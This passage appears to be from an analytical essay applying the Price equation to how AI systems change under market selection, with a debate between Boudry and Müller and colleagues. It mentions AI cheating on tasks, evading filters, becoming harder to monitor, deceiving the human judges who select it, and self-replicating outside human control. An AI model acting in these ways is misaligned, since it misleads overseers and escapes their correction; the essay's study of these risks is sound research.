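If car buyers move from small cars to large ones, the average car becomes heavier through sorting. This is variational change in Lewontin's sense, but it doesn't mean cars are adapting as organisms do. Engineers designed each model, and buyers chose among them. A large sorting term for AI could arise in the same way.

The missing ingredient is cumulative adaptation, in which new variants descend from earlier winners and build on their advantages over many rounds. Sorting among fixed products stops when the best available product has taken over. Harris demonstrates this by using growth itself as the trait. If lineages never change, the mean growth factor increases in each step by:

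ΔW = Var(w)/W

In the two-family market used to derive the Price equation, the growth factors have a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.167. If each family keeps its growth factor, the mean rises by 0.083 in the next step. It can keep rising towards 2.5, family B's growth factor, but can't exceed it, so adaptation can go further only if something produces new variants.

Chance can also change shares substantially. In the neutral condition of Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, each founder began with 5% of the population, but by the final round the most successful founder's descendants made up 32% on average. On average, only 6.7 of the 20 founding lines remained. If these lines had differed in sycophancy, sorting would probably have changed their mean sycophancy without any selection.

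The market with token charges had almost the same turnover, about two agents per round, but its leading founder's descendants reached 93%. That figure is evidence of selection only when compared with the 32%. We have no neutral version of the real AI market for comparison, so an analyst would have to simulate how much shares might move by chance, or look for the same pattern in several separate markets.

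Evidence of cumulative adaptation would require data from several steps and a record of which versions descended from which. One sign would be that heavily used versions leave more successors than little-used ones, and that the successors keep and extend whatever made their parents popular. Open-weight models are the best place to look because anyone can build on them. In a commercial family, a developer may replace an unpopular version as readily as a popular one, so having a successor is a poor measure of a version's success.

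### Claims that the split can test

The signs of the terms are more useful than their sizes, especially for a trait that makes AI harder to control, such as cheating on tasks. None of the writers predicts the sign of each term, but their arguments suggest the following signs for cheating if each downstream product that adapts a model counts as its own lineage.

| Argument | Within lineages | Sorting |
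|---|---|---|
| Companies and customers both favour well-behaved AI (Boudry) | − | − |
| Companies breed for docility, but later selection undoes it (Müller and colleagues) | − | + |
| Developers train towards the wrong target, and poor results slowly correct it (Lo and Zhao) | + | − |

The second row comes from a warning in the April paper, which Boudry quotes, that platforms may select for engagement or the ability to evade filters even if the original developers select for docility. The third comes from Lo and Zhao's finding that when an AI system evaluates itself against the wrong target, it reaches the wrong behaviour faster if it searches through more variants. Selection on actual outcomes can eventually correct the population, though perhaps slowly.

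Sycophancy is a poor trait for this test because a rise in it would not count against Boudry, who describes today's AI as "annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic" and attributes this to breeding AI to please people.

We can also test the claim that selecting for ability makes AI harder to control. This requires measuring how capable and how controllable each version is, then checking whether the two change together. The evidence from two OpenAI models is mixed. GPT-6 Astra kept within its permitted scope more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor, and one pair of models isn't enough to settle the question.

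Splitting the change cannot settle other parts of the dispute. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system of agents that rewrite their own code, and Müller and colleagues cite it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry objects that the agents' scores on two coding tests chosen by people largely determine which ones have offspring. The gains come largely from selection between lineages if each agent counts as a lineage, but entirely from change within the lineage if the whole system counts as one. Both splits are correct, but neither shows whether people are in control.

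Human control over which AI systems reproduce doesn't guarantee good results. In Harris's model, humans have that control, but if deceiving them makes a system more successful than its ability alone would, evolution selects for both ability and deception. A trait score based on the judgement of the people being deceived might not reveal the increase in deception.

We need different evidence to judge whether a system could start evolving without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking whether it can copy itself, pass on changes such as new prompts or memories, and generate variations. They would also examine what selects among the variants and which outside tools and computers the system can reach. They want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools, reward models and the models themselves. If these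 records also included usage and trait scores, researchers could apply the Price equation at levels that outsiders can't now see.

The two sides also disagree about how much caution is justified. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators should act before the evidence is certain, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society. Boudry answers that caution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged deadly air pollution from fossil fuels. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents, and the case for that ban doesn't depend on how many customers switch between chatbots.
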